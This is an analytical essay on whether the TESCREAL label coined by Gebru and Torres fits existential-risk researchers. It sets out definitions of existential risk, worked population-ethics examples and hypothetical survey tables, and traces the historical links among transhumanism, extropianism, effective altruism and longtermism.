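# Whether the TESCREAL label describes what existential-risk researchers believe

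## The seven movements and the study of existential risk

TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined it in 2023. They treat the seven as one connected group of ideologies, the "TESCREAL bundle", and argue that it drives the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match people across most intellectual tasks. Torres also applies the label to the study of existential risk, which covers human extinction and other disasters from which humanity could never recover.

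### Gebru, Torres and the acronym

Gebru studies algorithmic bias, or how automated systems disadvantage some groups of people. She co-founded Black in AI, a network of Black AI researchers. In 2020 she left Google in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She says Google fired her, while Google called it a resignation. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Speaking with Torres in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, she recalled first hearing about effective altruism more than ten years earlier and disliking how abstract it was. At that time an AI researcher could avoid people who talked about saving humanity from superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly everything. By 2023, she said, such people were behind much of the field's funding and several of its largest companies.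 She approached Torres about a paper because she wanted to trace the influence of eugenics on the effort to build AGI.

Torres came to the subject as a former believer. In Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, Torres wrote that nearly all of their academic research in roughly the decade before December 2019 went into promoting longtermism. The earliest relevant item on their curriculum vitae is a 2009 article on transhumanism, though most of the papers on existential risk date from 2016 or later. It also lists an introductory book on existential risks (2017) and a stay at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk from March to June 2019. Torres told Midlane (2025), in *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*, that they had also been a research assistant to the futurist Ray Kurzweil and that the months in Cambridge had weakened their faith in the whole outlook.

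Torres has given three reasons for leaving. First, reading scholars who were not white men made the futurist vision look impoverished. Second, Torres studied population ethics and found the arguments for longtermism weaker than Torres had hoped. Third, some utopian movements in history had become violent. Torres then did a doctorate at Hannover, which led to a history of Western thought about human extinction.

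Gebru and Torres coined the acronym because, while drafting their paper, they kept having to explain which movements each person they mentioned had belonged to. Their standard example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who is a transhumanist, took part in the extropian movement of the 1990s, was a founder of longtermism, and headed an Oxford institute that shared offices with the main effective altruist organisation. Torres proposed taking the first letters of the movements in roughly the order the movements appeared, as Torres explained in June 2023 in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. The word was already in circulation when the paper came out in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024.

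In that June article, Torres defines a "TESCREAList" first as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later as anyone with links to more than one of the seven ideologies. The second definition is much broader. It includes a person who reads a rationalist website and gives to malaria charities on effective altruist advice, even though that person may well not endorse most of the bundle.

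### What the seven letters stand for

The seven movements differ in kind, although Gebru and Torres call them all ideologies. Some are doctrines, which a person can accept or reject without meeting another adherent. Rationalism is a community. Effective altruism is a practical project that people join for different reasons. The writer Ozy Brennan, a critic of the label, makes a similar distinction in a glossary in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, describing rationalism and effective altruism as communities and the other five as beliefs.

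Transhumanism is the doctrine that people should use technology to overcome the biological limits of the body and mind. Its adherents hope for much longer lives, greater intelligence, and perhaps new senses such as echolocation. The end point is the posthuman, a being whose capacities far exceed those of present humans. The biologist Julian Huxley popularized the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay. The modern movement took shape in the late 1980s, and in 1998 Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. Brennan treats enhancement as the movement's core belief, whereas the entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology says the core belief is that mind is fundamentally information, so that conscious machines could one day make biological humans obsolete.

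The first organised group of modern transhumanists called themselves extropians. The philosopher Max More started the magazine *Extropy* with a colleague in 1988 and later founded the Extropy Institute. Extropians shared the transhumanist goal, but they also believed in perpetual progress and self-transformation, were hostile to state control, and wanted to build advanced technology as fast as possible. Their official reading list included Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*. The movement has since largely merged into its successors.

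Singularitarianism starts from the forecast that an AI system good enough at designing AI could build a better version of itself. That version would also be a better designer, so the next improvement would come sooner, and the system would soon far surpass human intelligence. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge popularised the term "singularity" for this turning point in a 1993 essay. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, and Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) brought the idea to a general readership.

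How many people count as singularitarians depends heavily on the definition. Brennan includes anyone who believes that humans will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium-term future, even people who dread the prospect and want to prevent it. In the June 2023 Truthdig article, Torres uses a narrower definition, which requires believing that the singularity will play an integral part in bringing about a technological utopia.

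Nikolai Fedorov and other Russian cosmists of the late nineteenth century wrote about settling space and physically resurrecting the dead. The C in TESCREAL refers mainly to modern cosmism, whose founding text is *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010) by Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who popularised the term AGI. Goertzel expects humans to merge with technology, upload their minds to computers, and eventually re-engineer space and time. This last ambition distinguishes cosmism from ordinary transhumanism, although Brennan regards cosmism as a near-synonym of extropianism.

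Rationalism here means the community that grew up around LessWrong, a website that Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and around his long series of essays on how people reason badly. It is unrelated to the rationalism of Descartes and Leibniz. Members try to form more accurate beliefs and make better decisions by studying known biases, putting numerical probabilities on their opinions and revising them as evidence comes in. AI has been a central topic from the start, but the community is distinguished by its practice of reasoning, and two people can both follow it and reach opposite conclusions about the future.

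Effective altruism is the attempt to work out, with evidence and argument, how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and then to do it. Its first organisation, Giving What We Can, dates from 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill began asking people to pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities. Peter Singer's 1972 essay on the duty of the affluent to relieve famine supplied much of the moral argument. Participants often calculate expected value by multiplying the worth of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. The movement first focused on global poverty and later took up farm animals, pandemics and AI. Taking part does not require any particular view of the far future. Brennan points out that large funders such as Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) divide their money between charities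 for people alive now and charities for future generations.

Longtermism is the ethical view that positively affecting the long-term future is a key moral priority (the moderate form) or the most important one (the strong form, which Torres calls radical). The word dates from 2017, although Torres and others held the view earlier. Nick Beckstead's 2013 dissertation is an early statement of it. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill argued for the strong form in a working paper first circulated in 2019, and MacAskill presented the moderate form to a wide audience in *What We Owe the Future* (2022).

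The longtermist argument needs three premises: future people matter morally, there could be an enormous number of them, and present actions can change how their lives go or whether they live at all. The famous figures are estimates for the second premise. In Torres's summary, humanity could last another billion years on Earth and at least 10^40 years if it spread into space. Bostrom estimates that 10^58 digital people could live in computer simulations, compared with about 1.3 billion people now in multidimensional poverty. The argument does not depend on numbers that large, because if humanity lasted even the billion years on Earth, nearly everyone who will ever live would be yet to be born.

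### Definitions of existential risk

Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in a 2002 paper, "Existential Risks", defining it as a risk where a bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), the best-known book on the subject, defines it more briefly as "a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Other writers use the term simply to mean the risk of human extinction.

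Everyone's death counts under all three definitions. They separate on other outcomes.

| Outcome | Bostrom (2002) | Ord (2020) | Extinction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineered virus kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One oppressive regime rules the whole world for good | Yes | Yes | No |
| People live on in comfort but can never become posthuman | Yes | Depends on what humanity's potential includes | No |
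| Digital minds with good lives replace biological humans | No | No, if the successors are moral agents | Yes, if only biological humans count |
| A war kills half of humanity and civilisation recovers | No | No | No |

The war in the last row is a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Researchers use the broader term "global catastrophic risk" for worldwide disasters, whether or not humanity survives them. Many prefer this term because it covers the events most people would expect a study of disaster to include.

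The third row shows the definition's connection to transhumanism. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom sorted existential risks into four classes. One class, the "crunch", covers cases where human life continues but humanity permanently loses the chance to develop into posthumanity. Under that scheme, a healthy and peaceful human race that remained unenhanced forever would count as an existential catastrophe. Ord's definition doesn't mention posthumanity. It leaves open what humanity's potential consists of, which he wants later generations to decide. Someone who thinks the best future is a just and stable life on Earth can therefore accept his definition unchanged.

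Torres and Brennan each paraphrase "existential risk" in a way that suits their side. In the Truthdig article on leaving the movement, Torres describes an existential risk as any event that would permanently thwart the creation of a techno-utopian world in space. Brennan describes it as the risk of extinction or of a greatly curtailed future, such as a dystopia like the one in Orwell's *1984*. Torres's version has a basis in Bostrom's early work, but it does not fit a researcher who uses the term only for extinction.

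### Counting people who do not yet exist

How bad extinction would be, beyond the deaths it involves, depends on whether it is a loss if future people never exist. Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being, so creating a happy person adds value just as making an existing person happier does. According to person-affecting views, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. The absence of future generations is then no loss in itself, because nobody suffers by never having existed.

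A hypothetical island has 100 inhabitants, each of whom can expect 40 more units of well-being. If they survive, they will have 900 descendants with 80 units each. There is a 1% chance of a flood that would kill everyone. Building a sea wall would remove the danger but would reduce each living islander's well-being by one unit, or 100 in all.

On the person-affecting view, only the living count, and they stand to lose 100 × 40 = 4,000 units. A 1% chance of that loss is an expected loss of 40 units. Building the wall takes 100, so the islanders should not build it. A total utilitarian adds the descendants' 900 × 80 = 72,000 units, for a total of 76,000. The expected loss is then 760 units, so the islanders should build the wall. Nearly 95% of the value at stake belongs to people who do not exist yet, and with Bostrom's figures for the actual future population, the share would be almost exactly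 100%.

The wall is worth building on both views if the chance of a flood is above 2.5%. At 5%, the living islanders alone stand to lose 200 units on average. So someone who gives no weight to creating new people can still put preventing extinction first, if they think the danger is large and near.

Philosophers have raised serious objections to both views. Total utilitarianism implies that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one that flourishes. Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shaped the modern debate, called this the repugnant conclusion. Climate change poses a problem for the person-affecting view. Large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century of heavy pollution, most of the people alive would be different individuals from those who would have lived in a cleaner world. If their lives are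 worth living, the pollution has made none of them worse off, and it is hard to explain on a strict person-affecting view what was wrong with it.

Many philosophers hold intermediate positions, and longtermism does not depend on total utilitarianism. In the Truthdig conversation, Torres grants that a transhumanist, an effective altruist or even a longtermist need not be a utilitarian, but maintains that utilitarian thinking has greatly influenced all of them.

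## What the TESCREAL claim says and how it can be tested

### The argument of the 2024 paper

For decades, most AI researchers built systems for one job, such as translating text or recognising faces. Gebru and Torres ask why so many people now want to build one system that can do everything. In the abstract of their *First Monday* paper, they trace the set of values that "motivates much of this goal" to the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics tradition. They add that the eugenicists' racism, classism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build AGI.

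In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Jaiswal (2025) lists Gebru and Torres's sources: writings by leading figures in the effort to build AGI, investigative reporting on projects and on the money that connects organisations, and scholarly histories of eugenics and transhumanism. These sources are good evidence of where ideas came from and who funded what. They are weaker evidence about ordinary members, because people who write manifestos or give away millions are not typical of a movement.

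From this material Gebru and Torres conclude that the seven movements share four properties:

- **Roots and communities.** The movements have a "common genealogy going back to first-wave eugenics", and many people today belong to several of them. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk are among the examples.
- **Utopia and apocalypse.** Members expect AGI to solve all of humanity's problems if its values match ours and to destroy us if they don't. Prominent figures who warn of the danger nevertheless say that the possible benefits justify the risk.
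- **Discriminatory attitudes.** Gebru and Torres quote offensive statements by leading figures and point to support for Charles Murray, a writer on race and IQ, and to a general preoccupation with intelligence.
- **Wealth and influence.** Jaiswal's summary names eight current or former billionaires, who together have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle.

Gebru and Torres also argue against AGI on grounds that do not depend on this history. An engineer can test a tumour-detection program on X-rays from patients whom doctors have already diagnosed. They argue that nobody can draw up such a test for a system that is supposed to do anything at all, so nobody can establish what it is safe to use for. They also object to the resources these systems consume, to the treatment of the workers behind them, and to companies that escape blame by describing software as if it were a person.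 They recommend building systems with defined tasks instead. A reader could accept all of these points and still doubt that eugenics has much to do with why companies are trying to build AGI.

One of the paper's objections applies directly to the study of existential risk. Gebru and Torres argue that treating AGI as a safety issue lets companies present themselves as protectors of humanity while they release unsafe products and accumulate power. This claim is about the effect of warnings, so it could be true whatever the people giving them believe. Warnings from a researcher who rejects all seven ideologies could still help a company in this way.

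Gebru and Torres qualify their thesis by granting that "not everyone associated with the goal of building AGI subscribes to these worldviews". Globaia, in a digest of the paper for a general audience, adds that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to these ideologies. So the thesis is about what started the race to build AGI and what steers it. An engineer may join an AI company for the salary and never think about posthumans, even if the founders started the company with posthumans in mind. A survey finding that most engineers are not transhumanists would therefore not refute the thesis. But the qualification also means that anyone applying the label to individuals cannot infer a person's beliefs from the fact that they work in the field.

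### How the scope of the claim has changed

Torres has used the acronym to make claims of quite different scope. A March 2023 Twitter thread was about the seven ideologies' influence on AI researchers. In Truthdig that June, Torres called the ideologies a central reason why companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind were trying to create AGI, while granting that Microsoft and Google were "of course driven by the profit motive". The 2024 paper makes a claim of roughly the same scope as the Truthdig article. DAIR, Gebru's institute, introduces the paper on an accompanying web page, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, as a start on explaining how AGI became a dominant goal in AI.

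The latest version of the claim goes much further. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, a guide for journalists published in November, Torres (2026) defines TESCREAL as "the dominant, orthodox worldview within Silicon Valley" and writes that every major company in the race to build superintelligence "directly emerged" from the movement. Torres says the founders wanted a posthuman utopia, and that profit became a significant motive only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022.

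These versions of the claim need different evidence. Finding a fair number of AI researchers who took their goals from the ideology would be enough to show that it influenced them. That would be only weak evidence that the ideology is the dominant worldview of Silicon Valley, which also includes companies that make products unrelated to AI research, such as payroll software and delivery apps. Supporting that larger claim would require evidence that leaders across the industry at least mostly accept the ideology.

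Only the broad version of the claim, which treats TESCREAL as a worldview, covers existential-risk researchers. The 2024 thesis concerns people who build or fund AGI, and someone who models the famine after a volcanic eruption does neither. The paper does mention institutions in the field. Globaia's digest, which follows the paper's table of affiliations, lists the Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute under longtermism, but this listing does not establish what their staff believe.

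Torres connects the worldview to the researchers through the term "existential risk". In the Truthdig article, Torres calls reducing existential risk one of the central aims of the TESCREAL community. That could be true even if most people who try to reduce existential risk were outside the community, just as Quakers oppose war but most people who oppose war are not Quakers. The 2026 guide connects the two groups more tightly by defining an existential risk as essentially any event that would prevent "a cosmic posthuman utopia". If everyone meant that, anyone who tried to reduce existential risk would be working for the utopia, knowingly or not. As the definitions in the previous section show, Bostrom meant something close to this in 2002, but Ord's definition leaves open whether the future at stake is such a utopia, and many researchers simply mean extinction.

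Torres knows this literature well, having ranked sixth in a 2023 count of the field's most prolific authors. The guide describes, in Torres's words, "what I believed when I was a member", so it is useful testimony about what Torres and close colleagues believed. The rest of the field may not have shared those beliefs. To test the charge, it helps to divide it into four claims that could each be true or false independently.

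### The descent claim

The descent claim is that the seven movements grew out of one another and, through transhumanism, out of eugenics. In the Truthdig article, Torres describes the bundle as a single entity that has existed since the late 1980s, with each new ideology arising from earlier ones. Torres compares it to suburbs that spread until no border separates them.

A historian would test this claim by looking for documents showing that founders moved from one movement to the next, that later writers took their main ideas from earlier ones, that the movements shared mailing lists, or that money passed between organisations. The claim would weaken if a later movement turned out to have substantial sources of its own. Effective altruism is the obvious case to check, since one of its sources, Singer's essay on famine relief, predates the extropians by sixteen years. A movement can have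 several sources, though, so finding another would make the transhumanist one less important without ruling it out.

Descent is also a separate question from the paper's charge about discriminatory attitudes, because a movement can lose its founders' prejudices or acquire ones they didn't have. Showing that such attitudes are pervasive now would require measuring how common they are among current members and whether they are more common than among similar people outside the movement, such as other engineers or academics of the same age. Quotations can show that some prominent members hold or held these views, but they don't provide that comparison.

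### The overlap claim

The overlap claim is that the same people belong to several of the movements. Supporters usually argue for it by listing well-known names, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky are good examples. Globaia's digest lists Bostrom under four headings and Yudkowsky under three. Five of the 18 people it names appear under more than one heading. That count understates the overlap, because the digest lists Goertzel only under cosmism but describes him as a transhumanist who took part in extropianism. But a more complete list of this kind would still include only leaders, who are the most likely to have founded or joined several movements.

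Better evidence would come from asking a broad sample of people about each movement separately and comparing the overlap with what chance would produce. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 existential-risk researchers answer a questionnaire, and 300 are longtermists, 200 are transhumanists and 120 are both.

| | Transhumanist | Not transhumanist | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Longtermist | 120 | 180 | 300 |
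| Not longtermist | 80 | 620 | 700 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

If the two beliefs were unrelated, 20% of the 300 longtermists would be transhumanists, the same share as in the whole group. That would be 60 people, but the actual number is 120, or 40%. Among the other 700 people, 80 are transhumanists, or about 11%, so longtermists are about three and a half times as likely to be transhumanists. In a sample this large, such a gap would almost never arise by chance, so the two beliefs do cluster.

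Transhumanism is unusually common among the longtermists in this group, yet 180 of the 300, or 60%, are not transhumanists. Of the 380 people who hold at least one of the two views, fewer than a third hold both, and 620 of the 1,000 researchers hold neither. Someone who used a label for the whole cluster to describe the whole field would be wrong about most of it, even though the statistics behind the label were sound.

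Longtermism and transhumanism could also overlap only because both are common among people who work on AI, even if the ideas are unrelated. Suppose that 400 of the researchers work on AI and 600 on other risks. Among the AI researchers, 240 are longtermists, 200 are transhumanists and 120 are both. Since half of the 400 are transhumanists, we would expect half of the 240 longtermists, or 120, to be transhumanists by chance. Among the other 600, there are 60 longtermists and no transhumanists. The totals match the table, but the two beliefs are unrelated within each group.

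That result would be consistent with the overlap claim, because the same people would still belong to both movements, but it would weaken the inference that one belief leads to the other. A careful survey would therefore record each person's field, age and education as well as their views. It would also need a definition of membership, because counting people who read a website, attend a conference or accept a doctrine will produce very different totals.

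### The shared-doctrine claim

The shared-doctrine claim is that members hold a common set of beliefs about humanity's future. According to Torres's 2026 guide, they believe we must develop superintelligence and other advanced technologies, re-engineer humanity, create or become a new posthuman species, and colonise the universe, where trillions of digital people would live in virtual worlds. Torres says in the Truthdig article that even the "doomers", who expect AGI to kill everyone, share this vision with the accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible.

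The claim bundles several propositions, and a person can accept some without the others. Expecting something also differs from wanting it. Someone may think that engineers will one day copy a human mind onto a computer and be horrified by the prospect. A fair test would include separate questions about whether people think each proposition is likely and whether they want it to come true, and would allow them to have no opinion. The claim would gain support if most members of all seven movements endorsed most of the vision, and lose support if endorsement came mainly from transhumanists and their immediate successors, or from a few famous authors.

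The test works only if the definitions allow a negative answer. Torres (2026), in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, writes that longtermism "is just libertarian (Extropian) transhumanism plus space expansionism", built on utilitarian ethics. Under that definition, every longtermist is a transhumanist. The 180 in the example would not count as longtermists, and so would not count as evidence against a shared doctrine, even though they give priority to the long-term future. If longtermism instead means giving the long-term future that priority, as longtermists themselves define it, researchers can find out how many longtermists want a posthuman future.

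Defenders of the label do not need to find people who accept all seven ideologies, because many useful concepts describe traits that often occur together but not always. For example, doctors diagnose metabolic syndrome when a patient has at least three of five signs, which include high blood pressure, high blood sugar and a large waist. Two patients with the syndrome may have just one sign in common. The concept is still useful because the signs occur together more often than chance would predict and together indicate a raised risk of heart disease and diabetes.

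Torres's June 2023 article, as the previous section noted, contains two definitions of a TESCREAList, and they set very different thresholds. Under the first, a TESCREAList endorses most or all of the seven ideologies, which means at least four, so any two TESCREALists must have at least one in common. Under the second, a TESCREAList is anyone linked to more than one, so an extropian cosmist and a rationalist who gives to effective charities would both qualify despite having none in common. Of the 128 possible combinations of the seven, counting none and all, 120 satisfy this looser definition.

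A cluster concept with such a low threshold can still be useful, but only if membership helps predict something about a person beyond what qualified them as a member. People who are both rationalists and effective altruists would have to be considerably more likely than others of similar background to hope for a posthuman civilisation in space.

Torres responds to those who point to moderate members by arguing that the most influential TESCREALists often champion the most radical views, even though not every member holds them. If so, the beliefs of a few people could matter far more than those of the majority. This argument partly concedes that members do not share a doctrine, and it relies on the power of those few to shape what others do.

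### The driving claim

The driving claim is that these beliefs cause people to build AGI, or to study existential risk, in the way they do. For the companies, the strongest evidence would come from the period before there was much money to be made from AGI. It would support Torres's account if founders gave utopian reasons in private letters as well as in public, and turned down profitable work that did not lead towards AGI. It would count against the account if companies whose founders had no ties to any of the seven movements pursued AGI just as hard, or if founders adopted utopian language mainly to attract staff and donors.

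In the essay on the Overton window, Torres discusses a *New York Times* profile from November 2026. It reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, was enthusing about Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* in 2007 and later became involved in effective altruism and rationalism. Torres takes this as confirmation that Amodei is a TESCREAList. This biographical evidence establishes the order of events, since Amodei was reading Kurzweil long before he co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Showing that the ideas caused him to found it would also require some reason to think that he would have done something else without them. And the motive for starting a company may not be what keeps it going. By 2026 investors had put so much money into AI that the race might well continue even if every believer resigned.

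Torres applies the label to both doomers and accelerationists. A shared vision of the future could explain why both groups think AGI matters more than almost anything else, but it cannot by itself explain why doomers want to stop developing AGI while accelerationists want to develop it faster. Some additional belief has to account for that difference, most obviously a belief about how likely disaster is.

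The claim needs a separate test for existential-risk researchers, since most of them do not build anything. One could ask what they would work on if they were certain that humanity would stay on Earth, biologically unchanged, for as long as it lasted. If they would keep the same priorities, the hope of a posthuman future does not drive their work. The sea-wall example shows how that could happen, because at a 5% chance of a flood, the lives of the present islanders are enough to justify the wall.

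People are not always reliable about their own motives, so one could also look at what they choose to study. Someone who cared only about a vast future in space would have little reason to work on a disaster that humanity was sure to recover from. If a researcher spends years studying a famine that might kill a tenth of the world's population, and doesn't think it could lead to anything worse, that is evidence of a different concern.

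## The argument from shared origins

Hardly anyone disputes that some of the seven movements are related, or that their intellectual predecessors include eugenicists. Even a defender of longtermism, in *Noticing the skulls, longtermism edition*, calls the tie between preventing existential risk and racist or eugenic precedents "indisputable". People disagree about how much the movements inherited from these predecessors and what that shows about people now.

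Some critics think shared origins show a great deal. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) describes a dispute between AI ethicists and alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It reports that some ethicists think the influence of the TESCREAL ideologies undermines the moral and intellectual legitimacy of alignment research. *Whose Safety?* (2026) moves from the eugenic roots of AI safety to the question of whom the field would save, and argues that the TESCREAL idea of humanity does not really include Black and marginalised people.

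### From Galton to the extropians

Francis Galton popularised the idea of breeding better people in *Hereditary Genius* (1869) and coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. Torres's Truthdig primer, *Longtermism and Eugenics*, distinguishes two kinds. Positive eugenics encouraged people with supposedly desirable traits to have more children, while negative eugenics tried to stop others from having any. California sterilised about 20,000 people between 1909 and the 1970s. Gebru and Torres call this the first wave of eugenics. According to Jaiswal's summary of their account, by the second wave advances in genetic engineering had made it possible in theory to "improve" people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres treat the TESCREAL bundle as an example of second-wave eugenics.

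The link from Galton to Julian Huxley is firm. Huxley was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. He saw eugenics as a means to transhumanism, and promoted the idea that humanity could "transcend itself" by controlling heredity. In 1962 he told a symposium that civilisation was becoming "dysgenic", meaning that the population's genetic quality was declining. An article on the University of Fribourg's website, which quotes the speech, calls him both an ardent eugenicist and the intellectual father of transhumanism.

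The link from Huxley to the extropians is much weaker. Some thirty years separate his 1957 essay from the first issue of *Extropy*. The word "transhumanism" survived, but people can adopt a word without the doctrine that first went with it. Torres's primer names nobody who passed the idea on between Huxley and the present-day philosophers who defend "liberal eugenics", which leaves decisions about enhancement to individuals and parents.

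Max More, the founder of the extropian movement, has claimed Francis Bacon as an intellectual ancestor instead. Alexander Thomas (2024), in *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, quotes More's suggestion that transhumanists replace the Christian calendar with one that starts in 1620, the year of Bacon's *Novum Organum*. People do not always acknowledge their influences, and eugenics would be an embarrassing one. But to show that eugenics influenced the extropians, a historian would need letters or early articles in which they drew on Huxley or his colleagues. A similar aim is not enough, because, as Thomas shows, other writers had the same aim before Galton was born.

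### From the mailing list to LessWrong

The record is much better from the extropians onwards, because the people involved argued with one another in writing. Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and Goertzel all took part in the extropian movement. Some messages from its mailing list survive, including the offensive one by Bostrom that opened Torres's series on eugenics in January 2023. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, their fullest defence of the label, Torres says that an extropian coined the word "singularitarian". In the Truthdig article of June 2023, Torres also credits the movement with passing on its values, including a commitment to rational thinking.

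Yudkowsky's early career connects the extropians to the AI companies. He published the essay "Staring into the Singularity" in the 1990s, and his Singularity Institute later hired Goertzel. Yudkowsky also started a conference, the Singularity Summit, with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. According to Torres, the AI company DeepMind got its first funding from Thiel through the summit. One of DeepMind's founders, Shane Legg, had worked for Goertzel and had given him the term "AGI".

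Torres said in the Truthdig conversation with Gebru that Yudkowsky's views shifted in the early 2000s, when he began to worry that the singularity might destroy humanity instead of bringing paradise. He kept the idea of a runaway improvement in machine intelligence but reversed his forecast of how it would turn out by default. Researchers who later adopted his concern about AI started from this revised forecast.

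The link from the Singularity Institute to LessWrong is also secure, since Yudkowsky founded both. He first published many of LessWrong's core essays on Overcoming Bias, a blog he wrote with the economist Robin Hanson, another veteran of the extropian list. But much of what the essays teach comes from outside extropianism. The material on biases draws on experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and the advice on updating beliefs applies Bayes' theorem, which dates from the eighteenth century. A reader could learn both without forming an opinion about posthumans.

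### Oxford, effective altruism and longtermism

Bostrom brought some of the extropians' questions to Oxford when he founded the Future of Humanity Institute there in 2005. Torres's best evidence linking the institute to effective altruism is that Toby Ord wrote an article with Bostrom and took a job at the institute before the movement existed. In the article, Bostrom and Ord argue that much of the opposition to enhancing human intelligence reflects a bias in favour of the way things already are. This is a narrower argument than the defence of transhumanism that Torres describes.

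Money also connected these circles. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, helped found the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Shared donors and offices gave ideas many opportunities to spread, but finding out which ones did requires looking at what people wrote.

Torres has given three different accounts of where effective altruism came from. In the primer, it begins with Peter Singer's 1972 essay on famine and takes shape in the 2000s, when MacAskill, Ord and others began investigating which charities do the most good. In the June 2023 article, it is "what happens when members of the Rationalist community pivot to questions of ethics". In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, Torres first writes that effective altruism emerged from rationalism, then corrects this in a footnote to say that both movements emerged directly from transhumanism.

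The dates best fit the primer's account. LessWrong and Giving What We Can both started in 2009, so there was hardly any time for one to produce the other. Ord's earlier work with Bostrom gives the footnote some support. But transhumanism seems unlikely to be the main source of a movement whose first organisation asked people to give a tenth of their income to charity.

Gebru has conceded part of this point. In the Truthdig conversation, she said that the "REAL" part of the acronym, which stands for rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, does not have to be transhumanist, although longtermists seemed to her very much like transhumanists. She saw the utilitarian habit of maximising some quantity in all the movements. That habit goes back to Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century and does not derive from Galton.

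The link to longtermism is among the best documented in the chain, including by longtermists themselves. People, texts and a specific argument all passed from one group to the next. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2020), of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, list recent proponents, starting with a 2003 paper by Bostrom and going on to Beckstead, the economist Tyler Cowen, Greaves, MacAskill and Ord. They observe that all of these proponents appeal in some way to the astronomical scale of the far future. MacAskill proposed the name "longtermism" in October 2017, according to a passage quoted in *Remarks about longtermism*. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, a hostile essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, gives much the same history and says that many of the early longtermists worked at Bostrom's institute.

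### Other ancestors

Torres writes in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* that all the other ideologies "emerged out of or were crucially enabled by the Extropian movement". Several of the most important sources of effective altruism and longtermism had no connection to that movement.

Singer's essay rests on the principle that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Nearly everyone would ruin a pair of shoes to pull a drowning child out of a pond. Singer argues that a child's distance from us makes no moral difference, so we should also give up the price of the shoes to save a child starving abroad. His argument has no premise about technology, intelligence or the far future.

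Derek Parfit made an argument about extinction in *Reasons and Persons*, four years before the first issue of *Extropy*. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to disagree. Survivors of the first war could rebuild, and the Earth would remain habitable for at least another billion years, so the history of civilisation so far might be only a tiny fraction of the whole. Nobody in the example leaves the planet or becomes posthuman. Parfit also helped to supervise Ord's doctorate, so Ord's personal tie to Parfit was at least as close as his tie to Bostrom.

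GiveWell contributed much of the method. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, two hedge-fund analysts, founded it in 2007 because they could not find out what charities achieved with their donations. Its staff look for good evidence that a programme works, such as randomised trials, and then estimate how much it costs to save a life. Karnofsky was not a follower of Yudkowsky, and in 2012 he published a long critique of the Singularity Institute that argued against giving it money. By 2016, however, he had come to treat advanced AI as a major risk. Torres's comparison with suburban sprawl fits this history better than the word "descent", because towns that began separately can grow until they meet.

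James Hughes and Eli Sennesh made a broader historical objection in their 2023 article "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". Hughes is a transhumanist who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Sennesh is a researcher now at Vanderbilt University. They argue that Gebru and Torres pick out the reactionary strands of these philosophies and ignore the progressive ones. They also trace hopes of remaking humanity to the Enlightenment and the socialist left.

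The Enlightenment part of their case is strong. Thomas, himself a critic of transhumanism, writes that it has "multiple lineages". Bacon imagined a society devoted to enlarging human power over nature. In 1748 Julien Offray de La Mettrie described the human being as a machine that science could explain part by part. The Marquis de Condorcet asked whether it would be absurd to expect the human race to keep improving without limit. All three wrote before Galton was born in 1822. Huxley and the extropians could therefore have drawn separately on the same older tradition. If so, the resemblance between them is not evidence that the extropians got their ideas from eugenics.

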